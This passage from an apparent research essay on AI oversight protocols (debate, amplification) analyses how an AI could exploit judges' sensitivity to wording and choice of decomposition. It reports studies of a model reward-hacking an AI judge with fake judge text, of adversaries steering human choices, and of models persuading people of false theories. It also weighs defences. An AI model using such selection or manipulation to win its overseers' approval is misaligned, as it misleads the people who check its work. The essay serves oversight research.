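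Answers that the AIs don't expect do become more important. Suppose a claim is true and Alice is honest, but judges unpredictably give the wrong answer to 1 question in 100. In a majority vote of 99 studies, one such error would hardly matter. Under the October protocol, Alice loses a run whenever a judge makes such an error at the bottom, so she would get through all 190 runs only about 15% of the time. Counting her losses instead of rejecting her after the first one would help, but a false claim might lose only 1 run in 64. The judges' error rate therefore has to be below 1.6%, or true claims could lose at least as often as false ones. Asking several people each question would reduce random errors enough, but it would not reduce errors due to wording. Li and colleagues don't discuss this, because in their model the judge's answer is correct by definition.

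Doubly-efficient debate allows even smaller shifts in the raters' answers. In the published proof, with K = 1, A's forecast must be within about a sixth of a percentage point of the share of raters who say yes. The formula requires about 20 million answers to measure that share. Constants in such proofs tend to be much larger than necessary, and a real version would use a looser test. But question order moved Clinton's rating by 7 points. An honest A could lose the debate if it forecasts how raters will answer a question by itself and they answer it just after a related one.

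The few questions that people do answer won't be typical either. Irving warns that the questions trained debaters bring to people could be very different from the ones people normally receive. If people misjudge 1% of ordinary questions, and the debaters steer every dispute into that 1%, people could be wrong every time. Developers can at least see which questions the debaters bring by watching them debate.

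Prover-estimator debate and the October protocol also assume that the split is sound. In the version by Li and colleagues, a rule that everyone accepts beforehand combines the answers, and correct answers to the parts must give the correct answer to the whole for any split the rule allows. This is hard to guarantee for values, because splitting a criterion can change its weight. If Alice is allowed to decide how finely to divide safety, she may be able to choose which of two triage programs wins, even though the combining rule works as intended.

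### Amplification

In amplification, a person both splits the question and combines the answers, so errors can enter in more places. The person might leave out a branch when splitting the question, like the ignition system in the shortened fault tree. The AI can introduce errors in its answers because it learned from people and may respond to the wording of a subquestion much as they do. Splitting and answering errors also interact, because the person reads each answer before writing the next question. A high first estimate of missed emergencies could anchor the later estimates and lead the person to ask mostly about dangers.

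The training cycle can then pass a shift on, because an AI trained on the person's overall answers supplies the answers to subquestions in the next cycle. Suppose the person's wording and combining add a new shift of 2 points in each cycle, and any shift already present in the AI's answers is multiplied by K. After n cycles, the total shift sₙ could be as large as

sₙ = K × sₙ₋₁ + 2

With a K of one half, the shift never exceeds 4 points. After five cycles, it reaches 10 points with a K of 1 and 62 with a K of 2. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes in recursive reward modelling grow from one level to the next. These figures suggest that mistakes can grow without limit if the person combines answers in a way that enlarges or preserves shifts, and that they stay small if the combination dampens shifts. Nobody seems to have measured K for a real person with a real set of subquestions.

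Combining the partial answers can go wrong even when none of them has shifted. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to handle pieces of evidence that share a source.

Amplification has no opponent who could offer the judge another wording. It is also vulnerable to obfuscation, because a person can unknowingly split a question into parts that the AI can't answer. But a person who writes the subquestions usually has no reason to want a particular verdict, whereas a debater always does. That advantage depends on a person writing them. If an AI eventually does this instead, as Christiano and colleagues thought it might, it will choose the wording, as in debate, but with no second AI to object.

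## Whether an AI could find and use these weaknesses

To exploit a judge's sensitivity to wording, an AI must be able to choose between questions, have some way to predict how the judge will answer each one, and receive a reward that depends on the verdict. An AI that words the questions therefore won't necessarily slant them.

Debate is designed to let the AI choose how to frame its arguments and to reward it for winning, and doubly-efficient debate also trains it to predict people's answers. In amplification, the AI can't choose the framing as long as a person writes the subquestions. Holland and colleagues point out that a protocol can reach the correct verdict and still let the AI choose the framing and order of the arguments.

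### Selection without intent

Training can lead an AI to exploit these weaknesses without planning to. Reinforcement learning makes an AI more likely to produce whatever has scored well before. Suppose an AI writes many slightly different question trees for the triage program, and reviewers happen to approve the program more often when the tree lists unusual emergencies or splits safety into several criteria. If approval earns the reward, the AI will write more trees like those, even if it doesn't know why they did better and doesn't want anyone to be misled.

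A simple calculation shows how much selection could achieve. Suppose there are many equally defensible ways to divide and word the triage question, and the share of reviewers who approve varies between them with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the versions land within 5 points of the average. Someone who picks a version at random can expect the average result. An AI that picks the most favourable of n independent versions can expect to beat the average by

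gain = σ × m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation and m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 versions, m(n) is about 2.5, so the gain is about 12.5 points. If a hospital requires approval from two thirds of its reviewers, a program that gets 55% on average would get 67.5% with the selected version and pass. Anyone who inspected that version would find nothing wrong with it, because it is as defensible as the other 99.

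Real decompositions are not independent. A hundred versions of one tree may share the same main branches, so if those branches make reviewers harsher, they do so in all hundred, and the AI gains nothing by choosing between them. If every pair of versions has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

gain = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

The table gives the gain in percentage points when σ is 5.

| Versions to choose from | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
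|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 5.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 versions would bring the program only to about 64%, and it would fail. Variety matters more here than the number of versions. Ten versions with a correlation of 0.5 help slightly more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.9.

The table also assumes that the AI knows how reviewers will respond to every version. In practice it has to predict this, and if its predictions correlate with the real responses at r, the expected gain is r times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, the AI would gain about 6 points from 100 independent versions.

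Nobody seems to have measured how much verdicts vary across defensible decompositions, so the figure of 5 points is a guess. If two equally common wordings give results 10 points apart, the standard deviation is 5 points. Question order moved Clinton's rating by 7 points, and the average gap in disease problems is 26 points. The guess therefore seems reasonable for questions that divide people, but much too high for questions whose answer is a number reviewers can look up.

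### Practising on a model of people

An AI can practise on a model of its judges instead of on live ones. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* with three simple computer tasks. They first trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice, using records of people doing an ordinary version of each task. Then they trained a second AI, the adversary, to steer that network. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

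In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary decided beforehand which squares would carry a reward on each turn, and tried to get people to choose one particular square. It couldn't simply reward that square more often, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The network had learned from 484 people. When 157 new people played, they chose the target square 70% of the time.

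Another task tested self-control. Over 350 turns, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. People made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random, while the 139 people who saw the adversary's order averaged 11.7.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary. The amount tripled on the way, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to make as much as possible played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the method for a fairer aim, training an adversary to make the two players' total earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap between them.

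In the tasks with squares and symbols, the adversary controlled only the arrangement of the rewards and symbols. The number of rewards for each square and the number of symbols of each kind were fixed. A debater who must tell the truth but can choose the order of the evidence is in a somewhat similar position.

The adversary's success depended on having a good model of the people it faced. Simulated people chose the target only 58% of the time when the adversary had been trained against a standard learning algorithm, compared with 76% when it had been trained on human data. With real people, the adversary trained on human data did slightly worse, at 70%, perhaps because the simulated and real groups came from different populations.

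These experiments were very different from oversight. The participants made quick choices for tiny payments, with no claims to evaluate and no opponent to warn them. The adversary could also watch a person's choices over many turns, while a reviewer may answer a leaf question only once. The effect in the self-control task was also small, at about two extra errors in 350 turns.

Later work has studied conversation rather than key presses. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is about predicting how people's beliefs change in manipulative dialogues with a language model. Developers' reward models are also already models of human judgment. An AI that trains against a reward model is practising on a rough imitation of its judges, including any habits it has copied from them.

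### When the judge is an AI

Selection is easiest to observe when the judge is an AI, because developers can ask it for as many verdicts as training requires. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was right, and those votes determined the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to monitor training.

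When the model worked alone, the judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. The model had learned to write fake passages from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

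Kenton and colleagues tried two other formats that matter for decomposition. In the first, they told the model to present its solution as short numbered steps. The model's accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps, then dropped quickly. They suspect that the formatting distracted the model from the mathematics, so this doesn't show that the judge was worse at judging steps, but the steps clearly didn't protect the judge. In the second, the judge saw two solutions side by side, and the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one.

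Adding an opponent kept the judge reliable for much longer. In this debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it worked alone and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

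But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result from training with debate" if developers don't restrict the players. They also mention a parallel study by Wells and others, in which a critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms.

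The players' instructions made surprisingly little difference. One critic was told to confirm correct solutions and mention only important flaws. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack as strongly as possible. Training could also improve behaviour. A solver told to give wrong answers gradually began solving the problems correctly, because correct solutions won more often. So if a hospital asks an AI to write neutral questions but rewards it for getting approval, the hospital should expect the questions to drift towards whatever gets approval.

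A solution written as if by the judge would probably not fool a human reviewer, so we can learn little about people from these particular tricks. It is more relevant that the model discovered a weakness the researchers had not pointed out, without being instructed to deceive anyone. Mathematics may even be a favourable case for the judge, since Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise when a question has no objective answer.

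### When the judges are people

Human debaters have found weaknesses in human judges without any training of this sort. In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI studied debates between people about physics puzzles, which have clear answers that most people find confusing (*Writeup*). One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The early debates had few rules and worked poorly, even with smart, motivated judges. When the honest debater asked an awkward question, the dishonest one could call it ambiguous and turn the judge's attention to something else. The team later added more structure, including a form of cross-examination.

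Ambiguity helps a debater by keeping the judge from finding out what the two sides disagree about, whereas a framing effect works on a judge who understands the question. In a physics puzzle, the honest debater can at least propose a precise definition and show that the answer follows from it. But in the triage debate, a debater who calls "acceptable" or "seriously ill" ambiguous is often right.

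In two experiments, Recchia and colleagues tested people as judges of an AI's answers. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose to 71%, still below what they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Half of them first read an argument the AI had written for each of the two answers. This made no clear difference overall, but this group did better on the questions where the AI was wrong.

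The second experiment comes closer to decomposition. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included a question about the exact meaning of the disputed word.

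The AI's questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Among the first 67 participants, who received a fixed payment, those with the questions did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a later group of 39, who could earn a bonus for each correct answer. Ten other people who researched without AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment.

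People became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The AI-written questions didn't correct this bias, and seem to have made people a little more doubtful only when GPT-4 was right. Compared with people who didn't have the questions, people who did moved towards GPT-4's answer just as much when it was wrong and less when it was right.

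GPT-4 wasn't trying to mislead anyone in this experiment. Experts judged that only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful, and a newer model might well write better ones. Participants could ignore GPT-4's list of subquestions, look elsewhere on the internet and take extra time, but they still caught no more of the AI's mistakes. There's little reason to think they would have noticed if an AI had chosen the questions to protect a wrong answer.

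### How far AI can move people's beliefs

Persuasion studies measure a related ability on a larger scale. The AI in these studies argues openly for a conclusion, so they test the effect of the arguments around a question more than the effect of the choice of question.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had 123 students discuss five science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned the AI an answer to defend and allowed it to say false things. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the AI always disagreed with the student. If it had been right in the first four, 95% of students switched to its answer. If it had been wrong in all four, 61% still switched, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The AI was no less persuasive when defending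 a false answer than a true one.

Students became more cautious when they could see that the AI had been wrong, but that caution disappeared when the researchers stopped telling them the correct answers. Across the experiments, people with feedback followed a reliable AI 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Reviewers never get this feedback on questions of value, and they may wait years for it on factual questions.

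The students were also easier to persuade when they started out unsure, and they had little confidence on the fifth question. A reviewer who sees a small technical question out of context may often be unsure too.

The persuasion experiments most relevant to oversight are those that restrict the AI to the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and people rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Nearly all the theories were false.

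| Model and instructions | Change towards belief when arguing for the theory | Change towards disbelief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the AI could lie, it was about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. Telling it to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead people by almost two thirds but hardly affected its ability to correct them. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI was supposed to support the theory but didn't, often because keeping to the facts led it to argue against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's effect without the instruction.

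The AI didn't follow the instruction perfectly, and an automated fact-check rated about 6% of its claims for the theories as false. But false claims can't explain the whole effect. In each of the three experiments in the table, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory still rose by 5 to 12 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The AI could mislead by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as a misleading decomposition does.

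In a fourth experiment, four newer models had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually refused to support the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. The ability to mislead people is therefore common among capable models, but developers have some control over whether a model uses it.

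We can't infer the effect on verdicts directly from these numbers, because the participants had chosen topics on which they were undecided, the AI spoke to them at length without an opponent, and the researchers measured belief immediately afterwards. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people's beliefs on eight topics moved 15.3 points towards an AI's hidden aim, but only 3.3 points when the interface pointed out the AI's tactics during the conversation.

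### Reasons for doubt

No published experiment seems to have let an AI choose among decompositions to get a particular verdict from human judges. In the closest one, by Recchia and colleagues, an AI wrote subquestions for people but had no reward for misleading them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary to steer people, but it didn't ask them questions. Kenton and colleagues rewarded an AI based on the judge's verdict, but the judge was another AI. The case that an AI could exploit these weaknesses rests on combining these results, and there are several reasons the combination might not work as well as its parts.

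Many of the effects, like that of framing on moral judgments, are small, but small effects can add up when someone selects them. Suppose a tree involves ten choices of wording, each of which moves approval up or down by 1.6 points. If the writer chooses at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total change in approval has a standard deviation of about 5 points. If an AI makes all ten choices in its favour, approval rises by 16 points. This assumes that the effects add, which they may not, since a reviewer who reads ten reassuring phrases in a row could become suspicious.

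Small effects are also hard to learn. Each of those ten choices creates a gap of 3.2 points between its two wordings, and an experimenter would need roughly 3,800 people for each wording to detect it reliably. An AI that learned only from human reviewers would face much the same problem, because few oversight programs will collect so many answers to similar questions. The problem mostly disappears if the AI trains against a reward model or an AI judge, which can answer millions of questions cheaply. The danger then depends on how closely the substitute shares people's weaknesses. The adversary's drop from 76% to 58% with the wrong model suggests that a poor substitute would be much less useful.

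Raters also differ in how easily they are moved. When Costello and colleagues compared arguing for a theory with arguing against it, the effects differed by about 39 points in the quarter of people who were easiest to move and 17.5 in the quarter who were hardest. People who trusted AI more were easier to move, and those who used it often were harder. These differences make it hard to tailor a question to a particular reviewer, especially if the hospital assigns reviewers at random. They protect less against wording that works on average, because the averages in framing studies already include people who don't respond. In the self-control task, people made more errors even though the adversary had no information about the individual it faced.

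An opponent who can object is probably a better protection. Having one kept the AI judge reliable for longer in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, and people judge some questions better after hearing a debate. When a second AI rebutted the false claims that participants had heard in support of a conspiracy theory, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But that AI had specific false claims to rebut, while someone who objects to a slanted decomposition has to explain what is wrong with a set of true and reasonable questions, and then persuade the judge that a different set would be fairer.

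The opponent in a debate is also trying to win, so its alternative questions may be slanted the other way. If the two AIs are equally good at choosing questions, the slants might roughly cancel. If one is better, the verdict will tend to favour it, whether or not its answer is right.

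## Which defences work, and what they cost

An opponent protects the judge only if it is about as good at choosing questions as the AI it opposes. Other defences depend more on how the overseer collects and combines the answers. The simplest is to ask each question more than once.

### Asking again in other words

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) describes a protocol that needs only one AI and tolerates some wrong answers. It works for ε-robust procedures, meaning those whose verdict stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

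The AI writes out every question in the procedure along with the answer it says people would give. It sends the overseer a short digital fingerprint of this list, so that it can't change an entry later, and proves that the listed answers lead to the verdict it claims. The overseer then picks about 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to people. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

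(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < e⁻² ≈ 14%

In the earlier example, 66 of the 99 studies support a claim. That majority would remain if any 16 answers changed, so ε is about 0.16 and 13 checks are enough. A procedure with a million questions would need no more than 13 checks if it could tolerate the same fraction of changed answers.

In this proof, an entry is wrong only if it differs from what people would answer. If slanted wording misleads people and the AI correctly predicts their answer, the entry passes. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and a verdict that depended on every answer would not mean much. They suggest making a procedure more robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open which real oversight tasks meet this robustness condition.

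How much rephrasing helps depends on whether the wordings mislead people independently. Suppose people answer nine wordings of a factual question, and each wording leads to a wrong answer 30% of the time. The majority answer is wrong only about 10% of the time if the errors are independent, but 30% of the time if all nine wordings share the same errors, in which case the eight extra wordings don't help. The other rows of this table come from the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes.

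| Correlation between errors | Majority of nine is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 1 | 30% |

If errors across wordings have a correlation of even 0.1, the majority answer would still be wrong about 10% of the time with an unlimited number of wordings.

Panels of AI judges tend to be among the weaker defences because their members often make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 in panels built from a single MiniMax model, and 0.94 to 0.97 in panels built from a single Qwen3 model. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent errors would predict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judging model called Jev was confidently wrong. A panel of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, reached the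 same wrong answer in 82 of them. These studies varied the judge more than the wording, but they suggest that nine paraphrases written by one AI would probably not produce independent errors.

On questions of value, rewording has a different problem. Suppose again that 70% of people accept the triage program when they read "catches 98" and 40% when they read "misses 2". If a share q of the wordings uses the first version, average approval is 40% + q × 30%. The program gets a majority whenever q is more than a third, so whoever chooses the mix can decide the outcome. Adding more wordings doesn't bring the result closer to anything we could call correct. An even mix is reasonable, but only as a convention.

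### When majorities contradict each other

Asking several people each subquestion creates another difficulty, which legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges and called the doctrinal paradox. A majority can answer yes to every subquestion while a majority answers no to the overall question. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes how this can happen in a court that must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. It can also happen among three reviewers who agree that the triage program is safe enough only if it ranks patients well and staff catch its mistakes.

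| Reviewer | Ranks patients well? | Staff catch mistakes? | Safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The conflict can be worse with more conditions. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One majority agrees that the danger is serious, another that the device would work, and a third that the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three workers oppose the purchase, because each doubts a different condition.

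List and Pettit prove that no voting rule, majority voting included, can guarantee complete and consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all voters alike and handles every question in the same way. In practice, a group usually either votes on the conditions and derives the conclusion, or votes on the conclusion alone.

Decomposition has reviewers vote on each condition separately, which can give a very different result from a single vote on the whole question. Suppose a program must meet three conditions, 60% of reviewers think it meets each one, and a reviewer's opinion on one condition is independent of their opinion on the others. Then only 22% of reviewers think it meets all three. If 25 reviewers vote on each condition separately, all three pass by majority about 61% of the time. If the same 25 vote on the whole question, the program passes less than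 0.1% of the time.

A long checklist is hard to pass when one person judges each step, but a majority vote on each step can make it far too easy. An AI that wants approval could therefore propose a separate vote on each step, and one that wants rejection could ask for a single vote on the whole question. For factual questions, the overseer should use whichever method people answer more accurately, which an experiment could measure. For the question of how many misses are acceptable, someone has to choose the method before seeing any votes.

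### Hearing the other side

Rewording shows each frame to different people. An opponent can instead show both frames to the same person, and political scientists have studied how people respond to this.

In 2004 James Druckman gave people the disease problem and similar problems in one wording. Some then also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem with people who had read it, and among them the framing effect shrank greatly and often disappeared. Discussion helped much less when everyone had read the same wording. This is good evidence for debate, because people who started with different wordings ended up giving similar answers, as the reflection standard requires.

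Three years later Druckman and Dennis Chong studied competing arguments on topics such as limits on urban growth. A strong argument swayed people more than a weak one, even when they met the weak one more often. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. But Chong and Druckman measured strength by asking other people which arguments they found effective, and an effective argument can be misleading. So an opponent who is right but has no persuasive argument may not be much protection.

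Two newer studies tested whether AI debate can correct beliefs that judges already hold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and half of whom were sceptical. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 with known answers, answering once before and once after three rounds with GPT-4o. In 448 debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and the judge could question both. In another 448 sessions, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

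In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and gave each person only one claim, so that earlier debates couldn't affect later ones. They also recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. For example, people who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would tend to wrongly answer a specific question about American policy towards them. The last two rows of the table combine the answers of small groups, and the weighted vote gives confident judges' answers more weight.

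| Study and judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, accepted the consensus | Debate | 64% | 71% |
| Same beliefs | One adviser | 63% | 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Debate | 62% | 69% |
| Same beliefs | One adviser | 59% | 64% |
| Carro and colleagues, individuals | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Individuals | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, groups | Debate, then majority vote | 43% | 63% |
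| Groups | Debate, then weighted vote | 46% | 65% |

Debate raised accuracy in both studies. The single adviser mostly didn't, although the difference between the formats was not statistically significant among sceptics. The adviser most harmed judges who had started with the right answer. In 140 of Rahman's sessions it argued against a judge's correct answer, and only 49% of those judges kept it. Amplification with AI-written subquestions resembles the single-adviser format in that nobody offers the person a different set of questions.

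Judges' confidence was also more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, on which lower is better and always reporting 50% confidence scores 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by always reporting 50%. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports a lead in accuracy of 4 to 10 percentage points for debate.

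The gain from voting suggests that people's mistakes are less alike than those of AI judges. When Carro and colleagues enlarged panels of AI judges from three to seven, accuracy did not change significantly. Letting the human judges talk after the debate didn't help; 63% were right before the discussion and 62% after. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18%. Independent votes therefore seem a safer way to combine judgments than discussion, at least when the judges resemble one another.

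An overseer can also keep only the answers that judges feel sure about. In the pooled human data, keeping answers with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but left only 28% of the answers. The larger gains among people who began with low confidence were not statistically significant. Filtering by confidence is unlikely to remove framing effects, since a person reading "catches 98" has no reason to feel unsure.

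These levels of accuracy are low for a protocol that rests on a few human answers. In the example with 99 studies and three levels, Li and colleagues' October protocol needs judges who are wrong less than 1.6% of the time. If a single judge is right 70% of the time after a debate, a majority vote would need about 27 judges with independent errors to reach that rate. In both studies, the researchers chose the claims beforehand, so the AIs had no control over what the judge ruled on. Carro and colleagues say their results concern average debates, not the worst ones a debater could find.

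### Challenging the questions as well as the answers

Some protocols let the opponent object to a split, but usually on narrow grounds. In the October protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's split is too sensitive to errors. In prover-estimator debate, he can only state probabilities. In Ought's experiment, the opposing expert could only add quotations.

A stronger rule would let the opponent offer a rival split or wording, which the judge must also answer. In the choice between the two triage programs, the reviewer would give safety 37.5% of the weight, so Program Y should win by 65 to 55. When the AI backing Program X divided safety into three criteria, the reviewer's weights drifted halfway towards equal shares and X won. If the AI backing Y could respond by dividing cost into three as well, equal shares would give safety one half. The weights would still drift halfway there, but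 safety would get 43.75% and Y would win, as it should, by 62.5 to 57.5.

This works only if the rules limit both sides. If Y's backer could divide cost into six parts, X's backer would want to divide safety into twelve, and the reviewer would soon be weighing trivial details. Capping the number of parts would prevent that, though a debater could still choose which parts to show.

The right to challenge also takes human time. If each side may propose its own split at each of three levels, the full tree of questions grows eightfold. A debate that follows a single path grows much less, but the judge has to compare two framings at each step instead of answering one question. Somebody also has to word the question "Which of these splits is fairer?", and people may answer it differently depending on how it describes the splits. The overseer can stop this regress by fixing the form of the challenge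 in advance. For example, the hospital could agree to keep its present system whenever the two framings lead to opposite verdicts. That default favours supporters of the present system, because an opponent of the program would only have to find one framing under which the program fails.

### Checking answers against one another

An overseer who can't tell which answer is right can still look for inconsistent answers. The easiest check on framing is to give complementary wordings, such as "catches 98" and "misses 2", to separate groups and compare their approval. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection), detecting a gap between 70% and 40% takes about 40 people per wording. Detecting a gap between 50% and 57%, the size of the order effect on Clinton's rating, takes about 800. An overseer could recruit that many people for a few important questions,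 but not for every leaf of a tree.

Another check is that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must sum to 100%. Suppose a reviewer gives three rival explanations of a missed emergency 50%, 40% and 30%. The total is 120%, which reveals the subadditivity that Tversky and Koehler studied. Dividing each number by 1.2 gives 42%, 33% and 25%, which sum to 100%. But the division keeps the ratios between the numbers the same, so it doesn't correct for a reviewer who rates the explanations too equally.

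Answers can also add up to exactly 100% and still be useless. Someone who knows nothing about the Jakarta stock index and gives each of four ranges 25% always passes this check, wherever the ranges begin and end. The check misses the bias because it compares answers within one way of dividing the question, and the bias shows up only when we compare answers across two.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed cross-examination to deal with deliberate vagueness by debaters. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater at any point. If the debater later gives a convenient meaning to an earlier statement, its opponent can ask the saved copy what the statement meant. In the triage debate, a broad meaning of "seriously ill" might help an AI's case when it counts the emergencies the program caught, and a narrow one when it counts those the program missed. The saved copy has no record of the later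 argument, so it can't tell which count is in dispute or pick the convenient meaning, and the judge can hold the debater to the copy's answer.

UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* notes that more recent debates between people have not used this method, and asks researchers to try to reproduce its benefit. That takes some care in the design, because nobody can save a copy of a human debater's state of mind.

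Cross-examination finds only disagreement between copies of the debater, so it would miss a slanted definition that training had taught every copy to use. It also tests the debater, while a framing effect is a fault in how the judge responds. Developers could reveal an AI judge's contradictions directly by showing different wordings to separate copies of it. With human judges, they have to compare different people, so they learn how a wording affects the group but not which individuals it misled.

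A judge can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The students who started from their social security digits gave orderly answers that still depended on an irrelevant number, and a judge who overlooks strokes under every wording is consistent too. The checks may make things worse if the AI trains against them, because it would learn to prefer slants that all the tested wordings share. They are best used to flag questions that need attention, since passing a check rules out only the kind of problem it tests for.

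### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

All the defences so far depend on the judge responding well to something, such as a second wording or an objection. In a May 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving proposed a rule that doesn't depend on this. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The rule then lets the opponent, Bob, overwrite some of their answers.

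Formally, Bob picks a classifier R, a rule that marks each possible question with 0 or 1. When the debate reaches a question x with R(x) = 1, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. He can't mark too many questions, because the rule requires

P(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions. UK AISI is less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic limits.

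The rule suits framing effects rather well. Suppose Alice uses the same flattering template for all her questions about missed emergencies. Bob can mark every question that uses it and write in the opposite answers, without having to persuade the judge that the template is slanted. Alice therefore has a reason to support her claim with several kinds of question, so that no small set of wordings decides the verdict. The drawback is that Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so a true claim fails if its only support lies within the set he marks.

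Bob's classifier covers every possible question, so he can't write it down. The post suggests using Cliff, a frozen copy of Bob taken before the debate starts. For each question, the overseer asks Cliff whether to reject the human answer, then resets him so that his replies can't depend on how the debate is going. The overseer also tests Cliff on questions drawn from μ. If he rejects none of 300, his true rejection rate is very probably below 1%. The scheme's weakness is that Cliff has to anticipate a great deal before the debate begins.

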